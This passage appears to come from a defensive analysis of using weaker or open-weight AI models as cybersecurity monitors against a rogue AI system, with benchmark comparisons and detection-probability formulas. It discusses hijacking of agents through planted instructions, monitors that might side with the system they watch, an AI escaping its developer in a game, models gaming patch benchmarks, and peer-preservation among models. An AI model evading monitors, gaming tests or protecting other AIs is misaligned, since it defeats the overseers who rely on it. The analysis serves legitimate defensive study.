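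On the range, small differences between models compound over the 32 steps. Suppose a model has the same chance of getting past each step and one failure ends the run. With a 93% chance per step, it finishes about 10% of its runs (0.93³²). With a 98.7% chance, it finishes about 66%. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry, but two models that look close on any one step can still differ greatly over a whole operation. Defenders can face the same problem, because an investigation that depends on a long series of correct judgements will fail much more often with a slightly weaker model.

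The missing step, turning a flaw into a working exploit, matters less to a defender than to an attacker, because an engineer can fix a flaw without it. If a model finds a flaw and shows that it crashes the program, that is often reason enough to write a patch. But when there are hundreds of flaws to fix, a model that can't tell which of them would give an attacker full control may lead its users to fix them in the wrong order.

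The way Kimi K3 was trained may explain its weakness at hacking and also make it less useful for diversity. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects the results to an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Kimi K3 would then have learned least about subjects Fable refuses to help with, including hacking, and might also share some of Fable's blind spots. If the accusation is true, a defender who pairs the two may be getting a weaker model and less independence than they would expect from models made by different companies.

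### GLM-5.3 reaches the top level

Within weeks, an open-weight model could do what Kimi K3 could not. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and held back its weights for two weeks because of its hacking ability. Japan's AI Safety Institute then tested it on ExploitBench, with one attempt per flaw for each model. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) gives the results. The top level in the table means that the model ran code of its choice or controlled which instruction the program would execute next.

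| Model | Average score (out of 16) | Flaws on which it reached the third-highest level or better | Flaws on which it reached the top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 31 of 41 | 8 of 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 19 of 41 | 1 of 41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 5 of 41 | 0 of 41 |

GLM-5.3 achieved full code execution on seven flaws. Its average score is 52% of the maximum, not far below the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, a model four months older. But the leading models averaged full code execution on 20 flaws in July. The comparison is rough because the institutes ran the test differently. For instance, CAISI gave GLM-5.3 three attempts at each flaw, kept the best, and got an average of about 9.8.

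The Japanese institute nearly reported the opposite result, because in its first run GLM-5.3 averaged only 0.61 points, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. According to the logs, GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the grading tool on 32 of the 41 flaws. The institute then changed three settings in the harness, the software that passes information between the model and its tools. The changes mainly affected whether the model had access to its earlier reasoning. GLM-5.3's submissions rose from 19 to 181, and its score rose to 8.34. GLM-5.2's score rose only to 3.37.

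A wrong setting cut GLM-5.3's score by more than nine tenths, far more than the difference between it and any other model in the table. This should worry anyone who plans to use an open-weight model for defence. The benchmark's scoreboard made the mistake visible, but a monitor with the same fault could raise no alarms, and its users might conclude that nothing was wrong.

The corrected score may also overstate GLM-5.3's ability. The 41 flaws are public, so the model may have seen analyses of them, or even finished exploits, during training. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, found direct evidence of this kind of memory in another test, in which it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful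 runs that Irregular examined. The code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only confirmed what it had already found. Irregular has seen closed models do the same.

This kind of memory helps a defender check popular open-source software, but not a company's private code, which no model has seen. A defender should therefore expect worse results on its own code than on public tests.

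The Japanese test also ran V8 by itself, without the further protections of a real browser, such as a sandbox that confines any code an attacker runs. But other evidence suggests that GLM-5.3's ability carries over to real software. Epoch AI found that the model could turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser before users had received the update. Someone else had already found these flaws too, so the result doesn't show that GLM-5.3 can discover new ones.

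GLM-5.3 is less impressive on long operations. Irregular tested it on 13 attack scenarios in simulated networks, where it had to choose a route, coordinate interdependent steps and recover from failures. It completed three at least once. Irregular had not seen an open-weight model do better, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models. Irregular had seen similar progress among closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. That could mean a lag of about eight months on long operations, although Irregular was describing a pattern of progress and did not directly compare the two models' scores.

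### Epoch AI's estimate and the closed alternatives

Epoch AI combines hacking tests into a separate version of its capability index, the Cyber ECI. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart report its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and the leaders in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

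Epoch AI's estimate is longer than the four months AISI found on narrow tasks, in large part because AISI measured the lag on release and Epoch AI measured it in October. GLM-5.3 was four to five months behind by Epoch AI's scores when it was released in August.

Defenders lose much less hacking ability by switching to a closed alternative. Because Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tie, a defender who can't trust one could switch to the other and lose almost nothing on the index. Something similar was true in the spring. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI concluded from its tests of GPT-5.5 that the recent gains were not limited to one model family.

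Rival flagships can also have different strengths. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% and Mythos Preview solved 65.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The open-weight GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the same puzzles. Opus 4.8, an ordinary closed flagship, solved 48.4%, which is closer to GLM-5.2's score than to either leader's.

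### When a developer removes hacking skills

Developers can also make an open-weight model worse at hacking on purpose. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released version solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version that kept the material. On the same test, the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, solved 85.7%.

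The drop of 9.5 percentage points doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. On CAISI's Elo scale, this is a loss of about 140 points. Even without the attack material, the released version still did far better than Kimi K3. Most of its improvement must have come from elsewhere, probably from better general programming. If so, a developer can't remove much more hacking ability without also making the model a worse programmer.

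Moonshot removed the material from both the text the model learned from and the exercises it practised on, which very likely makes the model worse at some defensive jobs. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot wanted to reduce the model's ability to find flaws as well as to exploit them, and finding flaws is much of what defenders want a model to do. A model that has seen few attacks may also be slower to recognise one in a log, though Moonshot's test didn't measure that.

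Writing patches and running routine checks depend more on general programming skill, which Moonshot tried to preserve. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. This suggests the model is still strong at programming, but it doesn't compare the model before and after Moonshot's changes.

Moonshot removes hacking skills from Kimi because it does not want to release open weights that push the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks. This makes sense against human criminals, who would download the same model as everyone else. But a rogue frontier model would gain nothing from Kimi's hacking skills, so removing them weakens only the defender in that case.

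Such a model is still useful as a monitor. If a monitor might be tricked, or might side with the system it is watching, it is safer for it to be bad at hacking. A defender could use Kimi K3.1 Pro to read logs and raise alarms, and GLM-5.3 or a closed model to search for flaws on machines with no connection to the live network. The defender could also train its own copy of Kimi on attack material to restore some of what Moonshot removed, but anyone else with the weights can do the same.

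## How weaker models perform at defensive work

Few researchers have directly tested models on defensive work, and many of the tests come from companies that sell security tools. Most studies use hosted frontier models, so evidence on open-weight models is comparatively scarce, according to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026).

Defenders lose much more capability by using a weaker model on some tasks than on others. On one 2026 benchmark, an open-weight model fixed almost as many known flaws as the frontier models did. On another, where the models had to find the flaws themselves, the best open-weight model found fewer than half as many as the leading model.

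### Finding flaws in one's own code

In this task, the model receives a codebase and must report each flaw and its location. Testers measure recall, the share of the real flaws that the model found, and precision, the share of its reports that described real flaws. Measuring recall requires code whose flaws are already known, so testers often use a version of a program from just before its maintainers fixed a batch of flaws.

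*DeepsecBench* (Ubl and Dodds, 2026), produced for the hosting company Vercel, tests how well models find security flaws. Ubl and Dodds picked 50 files as starting points in an open-source program, whose identity they keep secret, and compiled a list of 231 known flaws. Each score is the median of three runs. The security company Semgrep set a narrower task in *Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive* (2026). The models looked for only one kind of flaw, in which a program hands over a record without checking that the user is entitled to see it. Every model got the same prompt, which explained the flaw and suggested how to search for it.

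| Model | Type | All kinds of flaw: recall | All kinds of flaw: precision | Access flaws only: recall | Access flaws only: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 30.7% | 96.3% | 25.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 17.7% | 95.5% | 14.0% | 84.0% |
| Kimi K3 | open-weight | 14.7% | 77.1% | 22.6% | 68.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | open-weight | 8.7% | 62.5% | 23.8% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 5.6% | 81.3% | 21.0% | 91.0% |

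On the broader test, GPT-5.6 Sol found the most flaws, but its 71 were less than a third of the 231 known. Kimi K3 found 34 and GLM-5.2 found 20. Other closed models did much better than those two. Claude Opus 5, from a rival developer, found 65, and OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna found 53. False alarms made up about 4% of GPT-5.6 Sol's reports, 23% of Kimi K3's and 38% of GLM-5.2's. These percentages are less certain than the counts of flaws found, because a judge model decided whether reports outside the list of 231 were real.

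On the narrower test, the gap in recall nearly disappears. The prompt is a likely reason, since telling a weaker model what to look for should reduce its disadvantage, although the two tests also used different code. Kimi K3 still raised many more false alarms than the others. On the largest codebase, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 6%, compared with about 20% for GLM-5.2 and the closed models. Semgrep cautions that results from one codebase can't prove that its size caused the low score.

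GLM-5.2 had looked even stronger a month earlier. In Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), it had an F1 score of 39%, ahead of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and far ahead of GPT-5.5 at 20%. But that result came from a single run, and the models used different harnesses. When all the models got the same prompt in July, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 were level.

A third comparison, *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, ran eight models in the same harness. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, who run the security company Hacktron, asked the models to rediscover 15 flaws in a small web application. The fixes for these flaws came out after the models' training data ended. GPT-5.5 found 11, DeepSeek V4 eight, GLM-5.2 seven and Claude Opus 4.8 six. The researchers suspect that Opus 4.8's guardrails interfered or that its reasoning led it to dismiss real findings. They put the open-weight models roughly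 three to six months behind.

Fifteen flaws are too few to rank the models in the middle, but one notable miss was a critical flaw that let an attacker take over an account without logging in. GPT-5.5 and the second-tier Gemini 3.5 Flash found it, but every open-weight model and both Claude models missed it.

### What it means to point a model to the right place

Some tests give the model only the piece of code that contains the flaw, which makes the job much easier. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fort tested eight small or cheap models on a flaw that Mythos had found in the FreeBSD operating system, showing them only the function that contained it (*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*). All eight found the flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens.

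Fort then showed six models the maintainers' fixed version of the same function, three times each. In 12 of the 18 runs, the model still reported a flaw. Fort concludes that the system around the model has to filter out such errors. He also says the experiment doesn't show that small models could find the original flaw on their own in a full codebase.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much it helps to point a model to the function that contains a flaw. Five models, with eight runs each, looked for the FreeBSD flaw first in the whole file and then in the single function. Given only the function, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained how the flaw worked in all 16 runs, and Qwen 3.6-plus, which Semgrep counts as open source, did so in six of eight. Given the whole file, which is still a tiny part of an operating system, GPT-5.4 explained the flaw twice, and Claude Opus 4.6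 and Qwen 3.6-plus never did.

Less obvious flaws can be too hard for a model to find even in a single function. The security company ZeroPath gave Opus 4.6 435 functions with known flaws. With the best prompt and tools, the model found about a quarter of the flaws and raised many false alarms.

False alarms matter more as the search widens. Suppose a codebase has 10,000 functions, 20 of them flawed, and a model catches all 20 but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will produce about 500 false alarms, so only about 4% of its reports will be real. The same model would score 100% if tested only on isolated functions known to be flawed. A defender trying to find an unknown flaw before a rogue system does has to search the whole codebase and sort through the false alarms, although knowledge of the code and conventional scanning tools can narrow the search somewhat.

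Weaker models can still be useful to defenders as extra searchers because they sometimes notice flaws that stronger models miss. In Semgrep's whole-file tests, Opus 4.6 noticed the faulty FreeBSD function in seven of eight runs and Qwen 3.6-plus in one. On a second flaw, in OpenBSD, Qwen noticed the faulty function in all eight runs and Opus in none, although the function was rarely the main finding. Two flaws are limited evidence, but *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi, 2026) also found that no single combination of model and harness covered all the flaws.

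Extra checks can also limit a weaker model's false alarms. In Galea Curmi's study, the pipeline reviewed each finding from DeepSeek V4 Pro several times and tried to confirm it with a working demonstration. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, reports that 94.5% of the model's findings were real.

The survey also dates when each kind of system first did a job on real software without human help and got most results right. Open-weight models reached that point for finding flaws in April 2026, when Chrome's developers confirmed flaws that an agent running on Kimi K2.5 had reported. That was about ten months after the first system of any kind. The true lag is probably shorter, because a model counts only after someone has tried it on real software and published the result. On twelve security benchmarks, Lbath and colleagues found a lag of about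 eight months, somewhat longer than the four to seven months that AISI found on attack tasks.

### Models trained for one security job

A developer can also train an open-weight model for a single security job. Cisco released Antares, a set of open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The same week, the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. Mistral says Shieldstral matches models seven times its size.

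Specialised training could make up part of the gap at low cost. To find out, a defender would have to run Antares and a general model on the same code with known flaws and count each model's misses and false alarms.

### Writing and checking patches

A model given a known flaw and an input that triggers it can write a patch, which must remove the cause without breaking the program. Models have improved quickly at this. In *VulnRepairEval* (2025), the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, repaired about 22% of the real flaws it was given. On PatchEval, a different benchmark of real flaws, Lbath and colleagues report 2026 scores of 81 to 84% for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and 80% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model.

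The small gap of one to four points may understate how much worse weaker models are at patching, because most benchmarks use a weak check, counting a patch as correct if it passes the supplied tests. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes how a bad patch can pass by switching off the faulty feature or blocking only the one input that the test uses. A model can also copy the official fix from the program's version history. Open-weight models were among those that cheated most often in Gray Swan's tests, so such shortcuts may inflate their scores more than those of the best closed models.

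Maintainers' decisions are stronger evidence. Linux kernel maintainers merged patches from PortGPT, an agent that adapts existing fixes to older versions of a program and can also run on open-weight models. OpenAI's Defense Factory, a closed system that writes patches for selected partners, has the best record. OpenAI reports that 0.53% of the system's fixes had to be rolled back. Lbath and colleagues found no comparable figure for an open-weight model, so they had to infer its ability from PatchEval and PortGPT.

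The AI Cyber Challenge also doesn't show how much worse a defender would do with a weaker model. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran this competition for systems that find and patch flaws without human help, and the organisers planted flaws in open-source projects for them to find. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* reports that one entry found 28 flaws, six of them previously unknown, and patched 14. But that entry combined language models with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, so its result reflects the whole system rather than the models alone.

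Checking a patch is a separate job, in which the model must accept or reject a proposed fix, even when a wrong fix passes all the tests. Accepting a wrong fix is dangerous because people will believe the vulnerability is closed. On one benchmark, a model's verdicts agreed with a careful human reading 85% of the time. Lbath and colleagues call patch checking the least measured of the jobs they studied, and no one appears to have published a comparison of weaker and frontier models at it. Until someone does, a defender should be reluctant to let a weaker model approve patches by itself.

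For some defenders, the quality of the model matters less than the number of people available to act on its findings. By November 2026, Anthropic had sent 3,216 reports of flaws directly to outside maintainers, who had fixed 5% of them. A model that is better at finding bugs does little to help maintainers with such a backlog unless it also finds the most dangerous flaws first.

### Sorting alerts

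Security software raises far more alerts than staff can investigate, and most of them are harmless. The model receives one alert, searches the surrounding records, and either dismisses the alert or passes it to a person. Staff may never see a dismissed alert, so a wrong dismissal can let an attack continue.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded network activity. Of these, 225 came from an attack. In five common set-ups, the model missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts, often because it treated an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong. When the researchers had one copy of the model investigate, another challenge its conclusion and a third decide, the share of missed attack alerts fell to 3.1%.

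They also tested five open-weight models in the improved set-up, on 300 alerts that included 54 from the attack. Qwen3.5 9B, small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, caught 50 of the 54 with one false alarm, the same result as GPT-4.1. Gemma4 31B caught all 54 but raised 31 false alarms. Size was a poor guide to performance. GPT-OSS 120B, more than ten times the size of the Qwen model, caught 33, and Llama 3.1 8B caught five.

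This result is encouraging for cheap monitors, but it has two serious limits. GPT-4.1 was far behind the frontier by 2026, so the test doesn't show what a current frontier model would add. The attack was also noisy. Two kinds of website scan produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and a rogue system trying to stay hidden would avoid such scans where it could. Even the improved set-up missed four of the other five alerts, including one of the two raised when the attacker gained extra privileges on a machine.

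Other tests also leave out the most recent models. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) compared 11 models on incident analysis and alert sorting, but the newest were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Models do much worse at sorting alerts from code scanners, which flag suspicious lines in a program. shmulc's *Two Open Models vs the Security Benchmark That Humbles the Frontier* describes SASTBench, a benchmark on which about 89% of the alerts are false. At the best published score, about 17% of the alerts that the model called real would be real, compared with 11% if it called every alert real. A weaker model can't do much worse than that, but only because frontier models are so bad at this job.

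Fort found a similar weakness with a harmless piece of code that looks vulnerable. Several small open-weight models recognised that it was safe, while every GPT-4.1 model and every Anthropic model up to Opus 4.5 got it wrong. One snippet is weak evidence for ranking the models, but the result is a reason to test models on safe code as well as flawed code.

### Reconstructing an attack from logs

After an intrusion, investigators need to know how the attacker got in, which machines it reached and what it took. To test a model on this job, testers give it days or weeks of logs, ask for an account of events, and compare that account with a record of what happened.

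*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) covers four investigation tasks based on audit logs, the detailed records a computer keeps of its activity. Smaller models did as well as larger ones on many of the tasks. The way the researchers presented the data also affected the results, so some of a weaker model's errors may be easy to fix.

Tests of separate tasks leave out much of the difficulty of a real investigation, where evidence is spread over a long period and the investigator must decide which questions to ask. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) criticises an earlier benchmark, CyberSOCEval, for reducing security work largely to multiple-choice questions. In its own test, models read 51 days of raw records from a simulated company and try to identify traces of an insider threat.

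No published test appears to compare 2026 frontier models with the best open-weight models on a full reconstruction. The closest evidence comes from AISI's simulated networks, where open-weight models trail the frontier by longer than they do on single tasks. This suggests that the capability gap is also larger for full investigations.

### Reading hostile text

A defensive agent has to read material that attackers can write, such as emails, log entries and comments in code. In an attack called hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in this material, hoping the model will follow them. To test for this, evaluators give the model an ordinary task and material containing such instructions, then check whether it also carries out the attacker's task.

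CAISI tested how easily models could be hijacked in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. It first tried 31 publicly known attacks and chose the most effective one for each model and situation. None hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used automated red-teaming, in which a program keeps devising new attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than the other open-weight models but less time than the closed US models.

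The second result is more relevant to a rogue system, which could devise its own attacks rather than reuse published ones. However, it comes from only one attacker task and one route of attack, with five runs per model. The comparison also favoured the closed models, because CAISI left their developers' outer safety filters on and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The filters may explain some of the difference, and a defender could put a filter in front of an open-weight model too.

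Security work also differs from office tasks in that attackers can put text into logs just by causing events that a computer records. Lbath and colleagues cite an experiment in which such text misled a model. No one appears to have measured whether frontier models resist this better than open-weight ones.

### Where a weaker model costs little

Weaker models come closest to matching frontier models when they write a patch for a known flaw or sort noisy, familiar alerts. In both tasks, a person or another system has already located the problem. A defender could probably give this work to a well-chosen open-weight model and lose little, as long as a person or a stronger model reviews the patches.

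Replacing the best model with a weaker one most clearly hurts performance when searching a whole codebase for flaws, so a weaker model is better used there alongside the best one. Models also still have room to improve at resisting hijacking, where the harm from failure is harder to contain. A monitor that misses a flaw leaves the defence unchanged, but a hijacked one can dismiss alerts or misuse its access for the attacker.

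It is unknown how much capability defenders lose by using weaker models to check patches, spot quiet intruders and reconstruct long attacks. These are the jobs that matter most when a capable rogue system is trying to stay hidden, so defenders who plan to use weaker models for them should first stage such attacks on their own networks and count what the models miss.

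## How a capability gap turns into missed attacks

Most of the tests described so far give a model a fixed set of tasks, but a rogue system would choose its attack to suit the defence it faces. A defender therefore needs to know how often a weaker model catches a stronger opponent, and how much adding a second model helps. No published test appears to measure either with current models under realistic conditions. A few simple formulas can still give a rough estimate of how much protection is lost by using a weaker model, and an idea of what a defender would have to measure to improve that estimate.

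### One defender against one attacker

Chess federations use the Elo system to turn a difference between two ratings into a chance of winning. If an attacker and a defender each have a rating, the chance that the defender catches the attack is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((attacker − defender)/400))

A defender with the same rating as the attacker catches half of attacks. A defender rated 100 points lower catches 36%, one rated 200 points lower catches 24%, and one rated 400 points lower catches 9%.

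How much a weaker model hurts the defense also depends on whether the attacker or the defender started with the advantage. The table compares the best model with one rated 200 points lower, both against the same attacker.

| Best model's rating compared with the attacker's | Attacks the best model catches | Attacks the weaker model catches |
|---|---|---|
| 400 points higher | 91% | 76% |
| equal | 50% | 24% |
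| 400 points lower | 9% | 3% |

In the first row, the weaker model still catches most attacks, but it misses 24% of them instead of 9%. In the last row, even the stronger model catches few attacks, and the weaker one catches only a third as many. A defender facing a rogue system as capable as the best existing model can't assume the first row applies. For that, the defender would need some other advantage, such as better access to the logs or control over what the attacker can reach.

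### From general ability to skill at a task

The ratings in the formula have to come from contests of the relevant kind, such as one model hiding a flaw in code and another trying to find it, but a defender usually knows only the models' general capability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) compared general capability with contest ratings. Models played several games against each other, and each received one rating as a defender and another as an attacker.

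They proposed that skill at a task depends on general ability in three stages. Below a threshold g₁ the model is too weak to do the task, and small improvements make no difference. Above it, skill rises in a straight line. Beyond a second threshold g₂ the task is saturated, and further ability adds nothing. If g is general ability, α is the slope of the line, and s₁ and s₂ are the lowest and highest levels of skill, then

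skill = s₁ when g is below g₁
skill = s₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
skill = s₂ when g is above g₂

Engels and colleagues first tried this on a counting game. Two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who says 16 can always win, because the opponent can only get as far as 20. Models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' skill followed the expected pattern, levelling off once the models had found the winning strategy.

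A defender loses nothing by using a weaker model on a saturated task, and sorting noisy, familiar alerts may be close to saturated. Other tasks can have a threshold that only the best models have passed. Full code execution on ExploitBench appeared to be one of these in July 2026, when the leading models could do it and Kimi K3 could not.

Between the thresholds, how much skill the defender loses by using a weaker model depends on the defender's slope. If the model is 200 points behind in general ability and the slope is 0.5, the defender loses 100 points of skill, and an even contest becomes one that it wins 36% of the time. With a slope of 2, it loses 400 points and wins 9% of the time. The attacker's slope doesn't affect this comparison, since the attacker is the same whichever model the defender uses, but it matters over time. If attackers gain more skill than defenders from each improvement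 in general ability, defenders win less often with each new generation of models, even when both sides use the best one.

The slopes differed a great deal between the four games that Engels and colleagues used to represent oversight:

- In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. Both sides improved with general ability, and the villagers, who are the defenders, improved faster.
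- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a third judges who is right. Judges improved with ability, while debaters did not.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI that tries to escape from its developer and another plays the monitor. Monitors improved, and the escaping AI hardly did.
- In Backdoor Code, the attacker hides a malicious change in a short program and the defender reviews it. Attackers improved quickly and reviewers barely at all.

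Backdoor Code is the closest to real defensive work. Its slope for reviewers is nearly flat, so a weaker reviewer did almost as well as a stronger one. Reviewers also began with an advantage, since even the strongest attackers fooled the weakest reviewers only about half the time. More capable attackers did better because they produced working backdoors more often, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to use a cheap reviewer, but the backdoors were simple enough that people could often spot them, and a real attacker could spread a backdoor over many files.

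Engels and colleagues also estimated how often oversight would succeed when the attacker is 400 points ahead in general ability. The estimates were between 9% and 14% for three of the games and about 52% for Debate, where a judge who guesses is right half the time. These estimates assume a chain in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still, using whatever number of steps works best. That number could be one, so having the trusted model check the attacker directly could not have a higher estimated success rate.

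The estimates are of little use to a defender now, because the experiments took place in early 2025 and newer models have long overtaken all the ones involved. The researchers measured general ability by Chatbot Arena rating, which reflects the answers that users prefer. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4o, was only 274 points above the weakest, so a gap of 400 points is wider than any they could test. The more lasting result is that the same gap in general ability can weaken a defender a lot in one task and very little in another.

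For the same reason, CAISI's ratings don't belong in the contest formula. They also use a 400-point scale, but they compare a model with tasks rather than with an opponent. The PortBench results put Mythos Preview roughly 300 points above GLM-5.2. The contest formula would turn this into a 15% chance that GLM-5.2 catches an attack by Mythos Preview, but the test was about rewriting programs and didn't measure how well either model hides or detects anything.

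All of this is also about a single attempt. The odds change considerably if the attacker can try again or the defender can check the same event several times.

### Adding a second defender

Suppose a defender runs two models on the same events and responds if either raises an alarm. An attack gets through only when both miss it. If the first model catches a share p1 of attacks and the second a share p2, the chance that both miss is

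(1 − p1)(1 − p2) + r√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

The first part is the chance that both models would miss an attack if their detections were independent. The second part adjusts for r, the correlation between their detections, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when the models catch and miss exactly the same attacks.

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. For two yes-or-no outcomes, the covariance is the chance that both models miss minus the product of their separate chances of missing. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations, √(p1(1 − p1)) and √(p2(1 − p2)), gives r, and rearranging gives the formula. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use the same identity for stacks of safety filters. They point out that it holds only if both detectors see the same input, so the result can differ if the first changes what the second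 reads.

Suppose, for illustration, that the best model catches 90% of attacks and misses 10%. A second copy also catches 90%, but its detections correlate with the first copy's at r = 0.9. The chance that both miss an attack is 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.09, or 9.1%. Adding the second copy therefore doubles the computing bill but only reduces the share of missed attacks from 10% to 9.1%.

Suppose the second model is weaker and catches only 70%, but r is 0.2. The chance that both miss is 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.137, or 5.7%. The weaker model catches about 43% of the attacks that the best model misses, compared with 9% for the second copy. The gap between detection rates of 90% and 70% is substantial, at about 235 Elo points.

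At r = 0.2, the weaker model would need to catch only about 38% of attacks to match the second copy. The result is more sensitive to r than to the weaker model's catch rate. A weaker model that catches 70% is the better addition only if r is below 0.44.

For two models of different ability, r also has a maximum below 1. If one catches 90% of attacks and the other 70%, they can't catch exactly the same ones. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (Ali, 2026) gives a formula that puts the maximum at 0.51 for this pair. At that point the weaker model catches nothing that the stronger one misses, so the chance that both miss is back to 10%. For these two models, a correlation of 0.4 would be close enough to the maximum to remove most of the benefit of using both.

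### When the best model might fail completely

So far we have assumed that the best model always catches 90% of attacks. A portfolio is useful because this assumption may not hold. Let q be the chance that a shared flaw disables the best model entirely, so that all its copies fail together. This could happen, for instance, if the rogue system is a copy of the best model and can predict exactly which attacks it will miss. Assume for now that the weaker model is unaffected.

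The best model now catches 0.90 × (1 − q) of attacks, and the weaker model still catches 0.70. Replacing the best model with the weaker one therefore pays only if

q > 1 − 0.70/0.90

which is about 22%. For any two models, the break-even is 1 − p2/p1. The table gives the share of attacks that get through for four defences, with the same illustrative figures as before.

| Defence | q = 0 | q = 5% | q = 10% | q = 25% |
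|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model alone | 10.0% | 14.5% | 19.0% | 32.5% |
| Two copies of the best model | 9.1% | 13.6% | 18.2% | 31.8% |
| Weaker model alone | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Best model and weaker model together | 5.7% | 7.0% | 8.2% | 11.8% |

Adding the weaker model helps at every value of q, as long as it can raise alarms but not cancel them, and it helps more as q rises. It stops about four more attacks per hundred than the best model alone at q = 0, and almost 11 more at q = 10%. The second copy hardly helps in either case.

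A break-even of 22% is high enough that a defender would need a specific reason to think the best model had been compromised, such as evidence that the attacker is running on the same model. General worry about unknown flaws probably wouldn't be enough. The threshold depends heavily on the task and the substitute. If Ubl and Dodds's counts of flaws found are a fair guide, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol (71 flaws) with Claude Opus 5 (65) would be worthwhile once q exceeded about 8%, while replacing it with Kimi K3 (34) would be worthwhile only above 52%. On a saturated task, where the weaker model does just as well, any suspicion would justify the change.

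The break-even threshold also rises as the attacker gets stronger. For two models 200 Elo points apart, it is about 16% if the better model is 400 points above the attacker, 52% if they are level, and 66% if the better model is 400 points below. Defenders facing a more capable rogue system therefore lose a larger share of their protection when they remove their best model.

Assuming that the flaw spares the weaker model favours replacement. If the flaw has an even chance of disabling the weaker model whenever it disables the best one, the break-even rises from 22% to 36%. If it always disables both, replacement never helps. This is a real possibility for some flaws, such as the shared tendency to protect other AI models that *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes.

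### What the extra false alarms cost

Responding whenever either model raises an alarm also means responding to both models' false alarms. Suppose there are 10,000 harmless events a day, and the best model wrongly flags 1% of them and the weaker model 5%. The best model alone raises 100 false alarms. Adding the weaker model brings the total to about 550 if the correlation between the two models' false alarms is 0.2. Adding a second copy of the best model instead, with a correlation of 0.9, would bring it only to about 110. The weaker model helps catch attacks because its errors are more independent of the best model's, but for the same reason its false alarms mostly fall on different events.

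If there are also ten attacks a day, the weaker model catches one extra attack for roughly every 1,060 extra false alarms. At q = 10%, that falls to about 420. Whether the extra false alarms are worth accepting depends on how much damage a missed attack would do. They may well be for a rogue system that could copy itself to outside computers, but may not be for ordinary intrusions.

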